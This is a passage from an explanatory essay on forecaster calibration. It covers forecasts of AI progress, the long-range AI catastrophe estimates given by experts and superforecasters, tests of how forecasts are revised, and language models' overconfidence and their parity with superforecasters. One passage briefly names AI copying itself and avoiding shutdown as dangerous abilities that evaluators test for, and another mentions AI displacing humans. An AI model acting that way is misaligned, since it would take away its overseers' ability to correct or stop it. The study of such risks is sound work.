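With a correlation of 0.6, four questions count as about 1.4 independent ones (4 / 2.8). This figure is only a guide, because nobody has measured the correlation between the tournament's four results, and the results were not equally uncertain. But it is fairer to say the superforecasters had one or two bad surprises than four.

Adding similar questions helps very little. As the number of questions grows, the effective number of independent questions approaches 1/r, where r is the average correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.6, a thousand benchmark questions count as fewer than two independent ones. Detecting a 15-point gap in calibration takes about 70 independent questions, which is impossible to reach if the average correlation is above 1/70, or about 0.014. Results on language-model benchmarks within a single year are surely more correlated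 than that. More evidence has to come from other years and from questions with other causes, such as regulation or factory construction.

### Checking ranges before the outcomes arrive

In November 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini posted about 30 questions about the future of AI online for anyone to answer. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) complains that many people hold very confident opinions on the subject, and that five years earlier they would have been just as confident and completely wrong. Respondents answer half of the questions with a probability and the other half with a range they are 90% sure will contain the answer. Carlini offered to email them every January from 2026 to 2030 to show them how their forecasts were doing.

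Some overprecision can be detected before the outcome is known, when forecasters' 90% ranges overlap too little for most of them to be right. Suppose five people forecast a benchmark score and give the ranges 10–30%, 25–45%, 40–60%, 55–75% and 70–90%. No score lies in more than two of these ranges, so at least three people will be wrong, although each was 90% sure.

One such question doesn't prove that anyone was overprecise, since calibrated people may miss together on one question and make up for it on others. But for each question, one can find the value that the most ranges contain and calculate the fraction of ranges that contain it. The average of these fractions is the highest coverage the group could achieve. If it is below 90%, the ranges are too narrow, whatever the answers turn out to be.

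This check avoids the main problems with the tournament evidence. Nobody can pick the questions for their surprising outcomes, because there are no outcomes yet, and it doesn't matter whether the questions are related. Failing the check shows that people were too sure, but passing it doesn't show that they were calibrated, because it can't detect a shared bias. If all five people had said 20–40% and the score turned out to be 90%, they would have passed even though they were all wrong.

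As with the researchers' dates, the expert panel's disagreement can be compared with its stated ranges. Murphy and colleagues attributed 49% of the variation in the panel's forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between experts. The experts' forecasts therefore differed from the panel's average by about as much as their ranges allowed for error, so the ranges were about wide enough only if that average was right on every question.

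Suppose forecasts follow normal distributions and the panel's average misses by one standard deviation of a typical expert's stated uncertainty. The experts' 50% ranges would then contain the truth only about 32% of the time. This figure is illustrative, because a few extreme answers could account for much of the disagreement among experts, and some experts may have understood the questions differently. Still, the disagreement is better evidence that experts are too sure than the misses in mathematics are, because it covers all the questions on which they gave ranges and would be the same if AI had stalled.

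### Forecasts that were too fast

Some forecasts have instead overestimated AI progress, including nine of the twelve public predictions about 2025 that Taylor grades in *2025 in AI predictions*. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor marks this false "in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines is a poor measure.

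AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted one success among five settled predictions, the forecast of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four failures included the claims by Musk and Amodei, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's claim that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

Neither count measures how reliable company leaders are. Taylor warns that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI, and the Ledger sets out to collect the most attention-grabbing ones. These predictions were chosen for being striking, as were the panel's worst misses, which is why the predictions fail and the misses look so bad. Most of the predictions also lack a probability, so one can tell that Amodei's date was too early but not whether he was overconfident in it.

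The size of these errors is more informative than their number. Todd thinks that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that things they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen. Mathematics fits this pattern. According to LEAP, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, within a year or a year and a half. Another company's AI solved one after twenty months. Taylor also records a 2024 forecast by Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. He was wrong by about eight months, while the median researcher, asked at around the same time, was wrong by 28 years.

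Many panellists with high forecasts cited Hassabis's statement. Those with low forecasts generally either didn't mention it or dismissed what companies say. One of them quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. Even someone who expected only one such promise in five to come true would have given a 20% chance by mid-2026, twice what the median expert gave for a date eighteen months later.

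*AI 2027* is a more useful test than scattered remarks because it committed in advance to a detailed timeline. By Todd's account, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario. At those speeds, a milestone predicted for two years ahead would arrive three to ten months late. That isn't strong evidence of a bias towards fast progress, because the scenario describes what its writers considered the single most likely course of events, which they expected to be faster than their median forecast. The scenario also erred in the opposite direction by predicting too little revenue.

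The errors went in both directions, so not everyone underestimates AI, and moving every forecast earlier would be a mistake. It would have improved the researchers' and the panel's forecasts but made Musk's and Amodei's worse. Errors in both directions don't show that any one group's ranges were too narrow, because the researchers could all be too slow and the company leaders all too fast. To show that, the same forecasters have to miss in both directions. *AI 2027* did, and so did the participants in the 2022 tournament, who expected too little of language models and too much of hydrogen and carbon capture.

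That combination suggests that forecasters are somewhat too sure in general, and that each group also has biases that vary by subject. Widening ranges is then reasonable on almost any question, but shifting them is justified only on the kinds of questions where a group has a record of missing in one direction. The experts' record justifies a shift towards faster progress in mathematics, but provides little evidence about ride-hailing or drug sales.

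Forecasters with a good record on AI's abilities may not do as well on other subjects. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, wrote an earlier scenario in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Nardo (2026) checked it claim by claim in *Forecasting alpha is running out*. Kokotajlo had correctly predicted chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves, then agents, and came close on the size of the largest training run in 2024. His technical forecasts mostly held up, but those about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly did not. Nardo argues that these subjects increasingly determine how AI will go, and that extrapolating trends, which worked well for AI's abilities, either can't be applied to them or gives the wrong answer.

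## Forecasts over decades and of rare catastrophes

The AI forecasts that matter most to policy concern the next several decades, and hardly any have resolved. Old forecasts on other subjects are of limited help because, as the foundation Open Philanthropy points out, long-range forecasts were often too vague to judge later. There is a modest record of forecasts over one to twenty-five years, and there are some indirect ways to examine forecasts for 2050 or 2100.

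A long horizon is one of the few signs of a hard question that everyone can see in advance. If the hard-easy effect also applies to forecasting, people should become more overconfident as the horizon grows.

### How accuracy changes with the horizon

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years and cash prizes for accuracy. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved unambiguously. Open Philanthropy (2023) found that Metaculus's combined forecasts scored no worse on questions that closed about two years before resolving than on those that closed less than a year before resolving.

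But 69 questions are too few to rule out a large effect. The forecasts scored 0.70 on average, on a logarithmic scale where a forecaster who treats every value in the range as equally likely scores 0. The 95% interval for the effect of the horizon was 0.002 in either direction. This is almost certainly the effect per day, because a yearly effect could not be estimated that precisely from so few questions. Over a year it adds up to 0.73. An extra year could therefore have eliminated the forecasters' whole advantage over knowing nothing without the analysis detecting it. The 42 questions left out also necessarily included all those with horizons of more than six years.

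The forecasts do show signs of overprecision. When forecasters expected too much progress, the true value fell below their 10th percentile more often than between their 10th percentile and their median. With calibrated forecasts, it would fall between the 10th percentile and the median four times as often as below the 10th percentile. The forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, as in most of the later exercises, but overestimated progress in computing hardware and the number of research papers.

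PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists record predictions on any subject, has more long-range data. The table covers 47,548 forecasts by 1,846 people. The last column shows how far the forecasts would have had to move towards 50% to get the best Brier score, so a higher figure means more overconfidence.

| Horizon | Forecasts | Brier score | Best move towards 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 10.4% of the way |
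| 1 to 3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 10.4% |
| 3 to 5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 9.3% |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 8.2% |

The forecasters seem to have been slightly more accurate and slightly less overconfident about the distant future. On Metaculus, by contrast, accuracy was slightly worse at longer horizons. Across 798 yes-or-no questions on all subjects, the Brier score was 0.151 for horizons under a year and about 0.168 for longer ones. But the community median was underconfident at every horizon, and moving it about 30% further from 50% would have improved its score.

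Good scores on long-range forecasts don't show that the distant future is easy to predict, because people ask different questions about it. Suppose a website has equal numbers of one-year questions about close elections and ten-year questions about unlikely events. Forecasters score 0.20 on the election questions, where lower is better. On the ten-year questions, they score 0.05 when the questions open and 0.02 when a year is left. Ten-year forecasts then average 0.05, while one-year forecasts on both kinds of question average 0.11, even though forecasts of the unlikely events became more accurate as the date approached. PredictionBook's long-range forecasts include fewer high probabilities and fewer near 50%, which suggests that its users did choose more lopsided questions at long range.

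The single figure for overconfidence also hides a bias on PredictionBook, where events happened less often than forecasters expected, especially at long horizons. A straight line fitted to forecasts by the more active users suggests that events given 70% happened about 64% of the time at horizons under a year and 49% of the time at horizons over five years. Events given 20% happened about 17% and 6% of the time at those same horizons. At long range, the 70% forecasts were overconfident and the 20% forecasts were underconfident, so the errors partly cancel out in an average over all forecasts. The fit is rough, especially for the longest horizons, but moving all forecasts towards 50% would clearly have made the low ones less accurate.

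### Twenty-five years later

Asking the same people about the same things at several horizons avoids much of the problem of question choice. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert forecasting, did this with 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. He asked how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last of the answers could be scored in 2022, and *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The third column below gives the score of a hypothetical forecaster who knew what share of cases would see a change, but not which ones, and used that share as the probability for every case.

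| Question and horizon | Share that changed | Brier score from knowing that share | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

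Scores got worse as forecasts looked further ahead, partly because more changes happen in 25 years than in five, which makes the outcomes more uncertain for everyone. Compared with the third column, the border forecasts were about a third better at 5 and 10 years but only about an eighth better at 25. The nuclear experts kept a clear advantage throughout. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not.

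The forecasters became less able to distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't, at least on borders, but there is little sign that they became overconfident. Pooled over the three horizons, their squared calibration error was 0.002 or 0.003 on both topics, a typical gap of about 5 percentage points between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. At the 25-year horizon alone, they overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons by 6 points and underestimated border changes by 3.

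Tetlock and colleagues warn against reading too much into this result. They deliberately chose things that change slowly, and they concede that the study amounted to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) account for all the nuclear changes. The forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. AI has changed much faster than the list of nuclear powers, so the forecasters' good calibration may not carry over to AI forecasts.

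The study did find one error that could affect any long-range forecast of risk. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, independently, it has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a century. Most people who gave a risk of 10% or more over five years raised it by less for 10 and 25 years than a constant yearly risk would imply. They may have judged how dangerous a situation was and then adjusted only slightly for the extra time.

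### Does short-run accuracy identify the right view of long-run risk?

Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored yet, so one aim of the 2022 tournament was to find out what the most accurate short-run forecasters believe about 2100. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause one by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.1%. Experts and superforecasters also disagreed about risks in general. According to the *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* post, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause and a 6% chance of human extinction, compared with 9% and 1% among superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months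 of discussion.

After 38 of the short-run questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on them with their beliefs about risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

This result removes the simplest argument for either the superforecasters' 2.1% or the experts' 12%, which is that more accurate forecasters believe it. Short-run skill may still be useful for long-run forecasts. Luck has a large influence on scores from 38 questions, and it weakens any measured correlation, so a real link between skill and worry could have been missed. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, which is about the smallest that could be distinguished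 from zero with 169 participants.

Forecasts of nuclear war made in 1997 give a similar result. Tetlock and colleagues found that experts on the spread of nuclear weapons had put the chance of nuclear war within 25 years at 11%, while everyone else had put it at 18%. No war came, so the experts scored better. For the next hundred years, the two groups gave 40% and 42%, so even if the experts had proved to be better forecasters, using their estimate would have made almost no difference over that period.

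It's also unclear whether they had proved it. With a 5% risk of nuclear war each year, there is a 28% chance of no war in 25 years. If a war had broken out in the first decade, the experts would have scored worse than the non-experts (0.85 against 0.73, averaged over the 10- and 25-year forecasts). When a single catastrophe hasn't happened, the forecasters who gave it the lowest probability always score best on it.

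Still, Tetlock and colleagues note an argument for giving track records some weight, which is that ignoring them entirely would require certainty that whatever made people good at short-run forecasts stops working at long range. The next evidence will come in 2030, when more of the tournament's questions resolve. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

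### A 200-fold disagreement

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a Forecasting Research Institute project to find out why well-informed people disagree so much about AI risk. In April and May 2023, 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

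Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk, a reason that did not come from the sceptics' arguments.

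A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12% is odds of about 1 to 832, so the groups' final odds differ by a factor of about 200. At least one group must be far from the best estimate the evidence allows, but the gap doesn't show which one, or even that anyone was overconfident. If the right figure is 20%, the sceptics were badly overconfident. The concerned group was much too worried if it is 0.12%, but they were underconfident, because they were less certain of survival than the evidence justified.

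The sceptics' figure, however, is more sensitive to doubt. Anyone who thinks there is even a 1% chance that 20% is the right figure should give at least 0.2%, which is more than 0.12%. The median sceptic's forecast therefore implies less than a 0.6% chance that the concerned group is right. That is very confident, given that the dispute is among informed people who could summarise each other's arguments well. On the other hand, the organisers chose both groups for their strong disagreement, and recruited the concerned group through referrals from Open Philanthropy staff and the effective altruism community. A sceptic might reasonably think that almost any danger has a few experts who worry about it.

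Estimates of very small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In another survey the institute published in 2023, respondents who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5%. When the format was "1 in X" odds and the question listed some rare events for comparison, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. This is a reason to doubt that a figure like 0.12% is precise, but it can't explain the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group, because both answered the same question.

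Waiting will not settle the disagreement quickly. The participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would narrow the gap between the groups. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The organisers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for a typical pair of participants. Even humanity's survival until 2100 would be weak evidence for the sceptics, because the concerned group also thinks survival is 80% likely. Someone who initially thought each group was equally likely to be right should be only 56% confident in the sceptics if humanity survives until then.

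The two groups agreed about many other things. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI will exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI will cause extinction or another severe harm, such as the loss of half the population, within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the median concerned participant expected that in 2045 AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that many species died out when more intelligent ones arrived.

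The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress, but this is weak evidence that they also underestimated AI risk, because the sceptics already expected very capable AI this century. They disagreed with the concerned group about how quickly such AI would take control, whether it would develop dangerous goals and how well society would respond. Benchmark scores provide little evidence about any of these.

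### What the panel expected in 2026

Experts and superforecasters now give similar dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute found that in spring 2026 the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance of AGI by 2100, the same as the experts. If it arrives by then, the superforecasters' median date is 2047 and the experts' is 2050. This agreement is weak evidence that the dates are right, because both groups follow the same news and could share the same bias.

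There is some evidence that the dates are too late. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028. AI had passed three hours before the survey closed. If that length grew 4-fold to 10-fold a year, as METR's earlier results implied, it would reach eight hours in another five to eight months. But general intelligence requires much more than software, so an error of a few years on this measure doesn't directly imply an error about AGI.

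Later that spring, the panel forecast the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median answers under two assumptions about progress by 2030. Under slow progress, AI is a capable assistant, while under rapid progress it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table compares these answers with the 2022 tournament's forecasts, which used the same threshold.

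| AI catastrophe by | Superforecasters, 2022 | Experts, 2022 | Experts, 2026, slow progress | Experts, 2026, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2.1% | 12% | 2% | 10% |

The 2022 experts gave a higher risk by 2100 than the 2026 experts did, even when the 2026 experts assumed rapid progress. The difference probably reflects who was in each group more than anything that happened between 2022 and 2026, since the 2022 tournament recruited people who study threats to humanity.

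The rapid-progress forecasts imply a risk of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year for the rest of the century. The experts may think the danger is greatest soon after powerful AI arrives, or they may have made the same error as Tetlock's forecasters and added too little for the extra fifty years. The medians are consistent with both explanations.

These views can be tested sooner with forecasts of a smaller disaster. The panel estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters thought such an event, if it happens, is equally likely to come before or after 2035, which implies roughly a one-in-three chance by then. Such an event would favour their forecasts over the public's by a factor of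 only about two.

### Scoring forecasts against other people's answers

*The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* compares the 2022 tournament's long-range forecasts to opinion polls, because the outcomes depend on more intermediate events than anyone could account for. Nobody can check such forecasts for decades, but organisers can give forecasters a reason to be careful by scoring them against other people's judgements. They might pay each forecaster for predicting what a separate group of careful forecasters will say, or what a panel will later conclude.

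The expert panel's question about slow, moderate and rapid progress asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI. In 2025 the organisers reported the average answers as probabilities, with 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. A reader objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. If a pollster expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may be 90%. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, took up the same objection.

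Two people with different beliefs could both have answered 23%. One might be certain that progress will be ambiguous and that 23% of panellists will call it rapid. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panellist will call it rapid, and otherwise expect none to. Only the second person thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress in the ordinary sense. Someone who saw a 51% chance of unmistakably rapid progress could answer 51% if they gave the average share they expected, or 100% if they gave the most likely share.

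The organisers accepted the criticism. They changed the wording in their paper and in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which now give the result as the average expert's belief that 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. One can still treat 23% as a probability, but only as the chance that a panellist picked at random in 2030 will choose that scenario. The 28% for slow progress therefore looks less clearly wrong than it would as a plain probability, since some experts may only have been predicting that the panel would disagree. (The panellists certainly read the scenarios differently. Some of them thought that AI had already achieved the slow one, while critics complained that it was too ambitious for a minimum.)

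Scoring forecasters against other people's answers can expose one who is careless or eccentric, but not an error that everyone shares. In 2022, a superforecaster scored against other superforecasters would have done well by giving AI about a 2% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025. This is a serious weakness for forecasts of AI progress, because forecasters have often made the same errors about it.

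### Judging forecasts by how they change

Researchers can also look for overconfidence in how people revise their forecasts. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) starts from the idea that people who change their minds for good reasons should, on average, become more certain. It measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero when the answer is known. For someone who uses information properly, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

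To prove this, let p be today's forecast and q the next one. A good forecaster can't expect to revise in a particular direction, so the average of q must be p. The average of (q − p)² then simplifies to the average of q² minus p². The average fall in uncertainty, from p(1 − p) to q(1 − q), simplifies to the same expression.

A forecast of 10% begins with an uncertainty of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the answer arrives all at once, the squared change in the forecast has a 10% chance of being 0.81 and a 90% chance of being 0.01, so the expected movement is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. The total is the same if the news comes in stages. For example, the forecast might first rise to 40%, with a 25% chance, or fall to zero, with a 75% chance. The expected movement in that step is 0.25 × 0.09 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.03. A forecast of 40% has 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 of expected movement left, and the chance of reaching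 40% is 25%, so this adds 0.06, for a total of 0.09.

Too much movement means that forecasts tend to drift back towards 50%, so they were overconfident to begin with. Researchers can detect this before anyone knows the outcomes. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved 20% more than they should have, and people whose forecasts moved too much on one question tended to have the same problem on others. Random slips in stating a probability also create extra movement, but Augenblick and Rabin calculated that the slips would have to be implausibly large to account for the 20%.

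The test needs many forecasts. For a single question that starts at 50%, the expected movement is 0.25, but a good forecaster can exceed that by bad luck. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a good forecaster's movement exceeds about 2.07 less than 5% of the time, and they believe the true limit is nearer 1.31. Too little movement on one question proves nothing, because a forecast can move gradually to the right answer.

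The movement of a forecast is an especially weak test of calibration for rare catastrophes. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.12% chance should expect a total movement of about 0.0012. If the catastrophe would come without warning, 99.9% of that expected movement comes from the case where it happens, so until then a sceptic who never revises their forecast looks the same as a well-calibrated one.

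### Shifting dates for AGI

AGI forecasters have often changed their minds. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, as did several other well-known forecasters. People who reverse themselves within eighteen months may have been too sure of their earlier dates.

One can't test this from the dates alone. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could come from a good forecaster who gives some chance to sufficiently extreme outcomes. As with the researcher survey's 13-year shift, one has to know how wide the forecasts were. Asking for the probability of AGI by a fixed year avoids this problem, because a probability already includes the forecaster's uncertainty.

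Suppose a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2035 goes from 50% to 30% and back to 50%. The squared changes add up to 0.08, and all of that movement is excess because the forecaster ends up no more certain than before. It would take 17 such round trips to pass even the lower limit of 1.31, so a single reversal does not prove overconfidence. Looking at many forecasters provides less evidence than it would if their changes were independent, since they were reacting to the same few model releases.

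Forecast dates that keep moving in one direction aren't necessarily a fault either. A forecaster might give AGI a constant 3% chance of arriving each year, which makes the expected wait about 33 years. Each year there is a 97% chance that AGI doesn't arrive and the expected date moves one year later, and a 3% chance that it arrives and the date jumps about 32 years earlier. Weighted by probability, these shifts cancel exactly, although an observer would probably see the forecaster postpone AGI year after year. Repeated shifts are suspicious only if the forecaster could have predicted their average direction, counting the rare large jumps as well as the common small steps.

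The expert panel provides a better test, because 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same question in summer 2025 and spring 2026. They gave probabilities for how much AI will have changed society by 2040, using forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The averages changed little, but 15% of individuals moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

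These large revisions alone put the average squared change above 0.26. The experts' averaged probabilities in 2026 have a variance of roughly 1.4, assuming most of the probability they put below level 8 was on levels 6 and 7. That includes disagreement between experts, so the typical person's own variance must be smaller. The revisions would therefore be justified only if people had resolved at least about a fifth of their uncertainty about 2040 in nine months. A great deal happened in AI in that time, but people who had seen the same news made large revisions in opposite directions. This suggests that many of them made a new rough guess each time and stated it more precisely than their opinions could support.

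## Language models as forecasters

People who forecast AI progress answer too few independent questions for researchers to check their calibration properly. Language models can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon, so researchers can measure much more precisely how the models' confidence changes with difficulty. On general questions about the near future, the best systems now forecast about as well as skilled humans. There is much less evidence about how well they forecast AI progress.

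### Confidence on questions with known answers

Michael and colleagues gave eleven models five existing tests and asked them for the probability that each of their answers was right. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which limited their freedom to pick the most striking analysis afterwards. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate. The table gives averages for each test, with every model counted equally.

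| Test | Correct | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam | 59% | 84% | 25 points too high |
| Judging whether a supplied answer is true | 52% | 69% | 17 too high |
| True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | 10 too high |
| Reading comprehension from a college entrance exam | 94% | 82% | 12 too low |
| Science trivia | 96% | 91% | 5 too low |

(In the second test the researchers supplied the answers, so 52% is the share of answers that were true and not the models' score.)

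The logic puzzles were hard for only some of the models, and only those models were overconfident. Four models solved about 96% of the puzzles and were 94% confident. The other seven solved 37%, when guessing would get 20%, and were 78% confident.

Ranking tests by how well the models did on them can by itself produce a hard-easy effect. But luck would typically move a score on 86 puzzles by only about five points, and these seven models were overconfident by 41 points. A bigger worry is that Michael and colleagues dropped every question that any model had failed to answer in a usable form. This cut the exam from 230 puzzles to 86, and the dropped puzzles may have differed from the rest.

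The paper's own test, LifeEval, avoids both the sorting and the luck by taking the true probabilities from life tables. When a guess at someone's age at death had to be right to within one year, the models' confidence was 34.2%, compared with a true probability of 9.6%. With a margin of twenty years, their confidence was 80.5%, compared with a true probability of 92.0%.

Michael and colleagues also calculated how steeply each model's overconfidence rose with difficulty. A slope of 0 means confidence falls exactly as fast as accuracy when questions get harder, and a slope of 1 means confidence doesn't fall at all. The six ordinary chat models had an average slope of 0.73. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of almost exactly 1, averaging about 80% confidence however hard the question was. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had an average slope of 0.17.

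Some of the reasoning models may have done well because they had memorised the life tables. An automated check found strong signs of this in about 71% of the responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, but almost none in the responses from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Those two Claude models had slopes of 0.18 and 0.33, well below those of every chat model except Gemini 2.5 Flash. The hard-easy effect also remained when Michael and colleagues analysed only the responses with no sign of memorised tables.

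Some of the LifeEval result could still be an artefact of random slips in stating a probability, but the slips would have to be enormous to raise an average of 9.6% to 34.2%. Michael and colleagues may well be right that the result arises because confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, but the error still matters. Anyone using these models' answers should have discounted the models' confidence on the one-year questions, and could have known to do so before seeing any outcome.

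It may even be sensible for a model that can't work out the odds to stay near its usual confidence, as the students did when they estimated their quiz scores. The reasoning models could work out more of the odds, and their hard-easy effect was much smaller. All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may show a smaller effect on questions like these, where careful thought reveals the difficulty.

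*Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports a similar pattern in twelve models. It compared the models' accuracy with an estimate of success based on how much effort they expected a task to take. The estimates were about right on average on standard tasks, but about 13 points too high on hard ones. The gap was larger on hard tasks for all twelve models.

### Level with skilled humans on general questions

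The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores models and humans on questions about the future. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are market questions, taken from prediction platforms. In October 2025 the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*

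Nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best of them, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were 14% to 16%, so the case for parity is weaker.

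Metaculus compares a team of its ten top-ranked bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. On each yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability they gave the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave it. The bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, so they typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they scored −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer. The summer score corresponds to a difference of about 0.3%, far too small to distinguish from luck, but four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

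In Wilson's analysis of the spring round, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), the bots were ahead of the pros by 3.5 points on the 27 questions that asked for a number, but behind by 2.5 on the 63 yes-or-no questions and by 5.0 on the nine multiple-choice questions. These samples are small.

The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the average scores were nearly equal because when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. This would happen if the professionals were more confident. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 90% while another says 80%. The forecaster who says 90% scores 12 points more than the other if the event happens and 69 points less if it doesn't, which averages to a loss of about 4 points. The bots may therefore have been more cautious, although the same pattern could arise if the professionals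 misread a few questions.

Bots also do well in open competition. On 20 August 2026 they held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), who works with one of the companies that make the bots. Each cup has only about fifty questions, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes, so luck has a large effect on the rankings.

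These results came sooner than superforecasters had expected. In February 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, and the median superforecaster said 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. That forecast looks late, though it isn't wrong yet, since parity is not the same as winning. The Forecasting Research Institute did better with a straight line through past scores, which it used in October 2025 to project parity for late 2026. Its update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, projected parity in June 2026 for dataset questions and August for market questions. AI systems drew level on dataset questions in May, and the July announcement reported one ahead on market questions.

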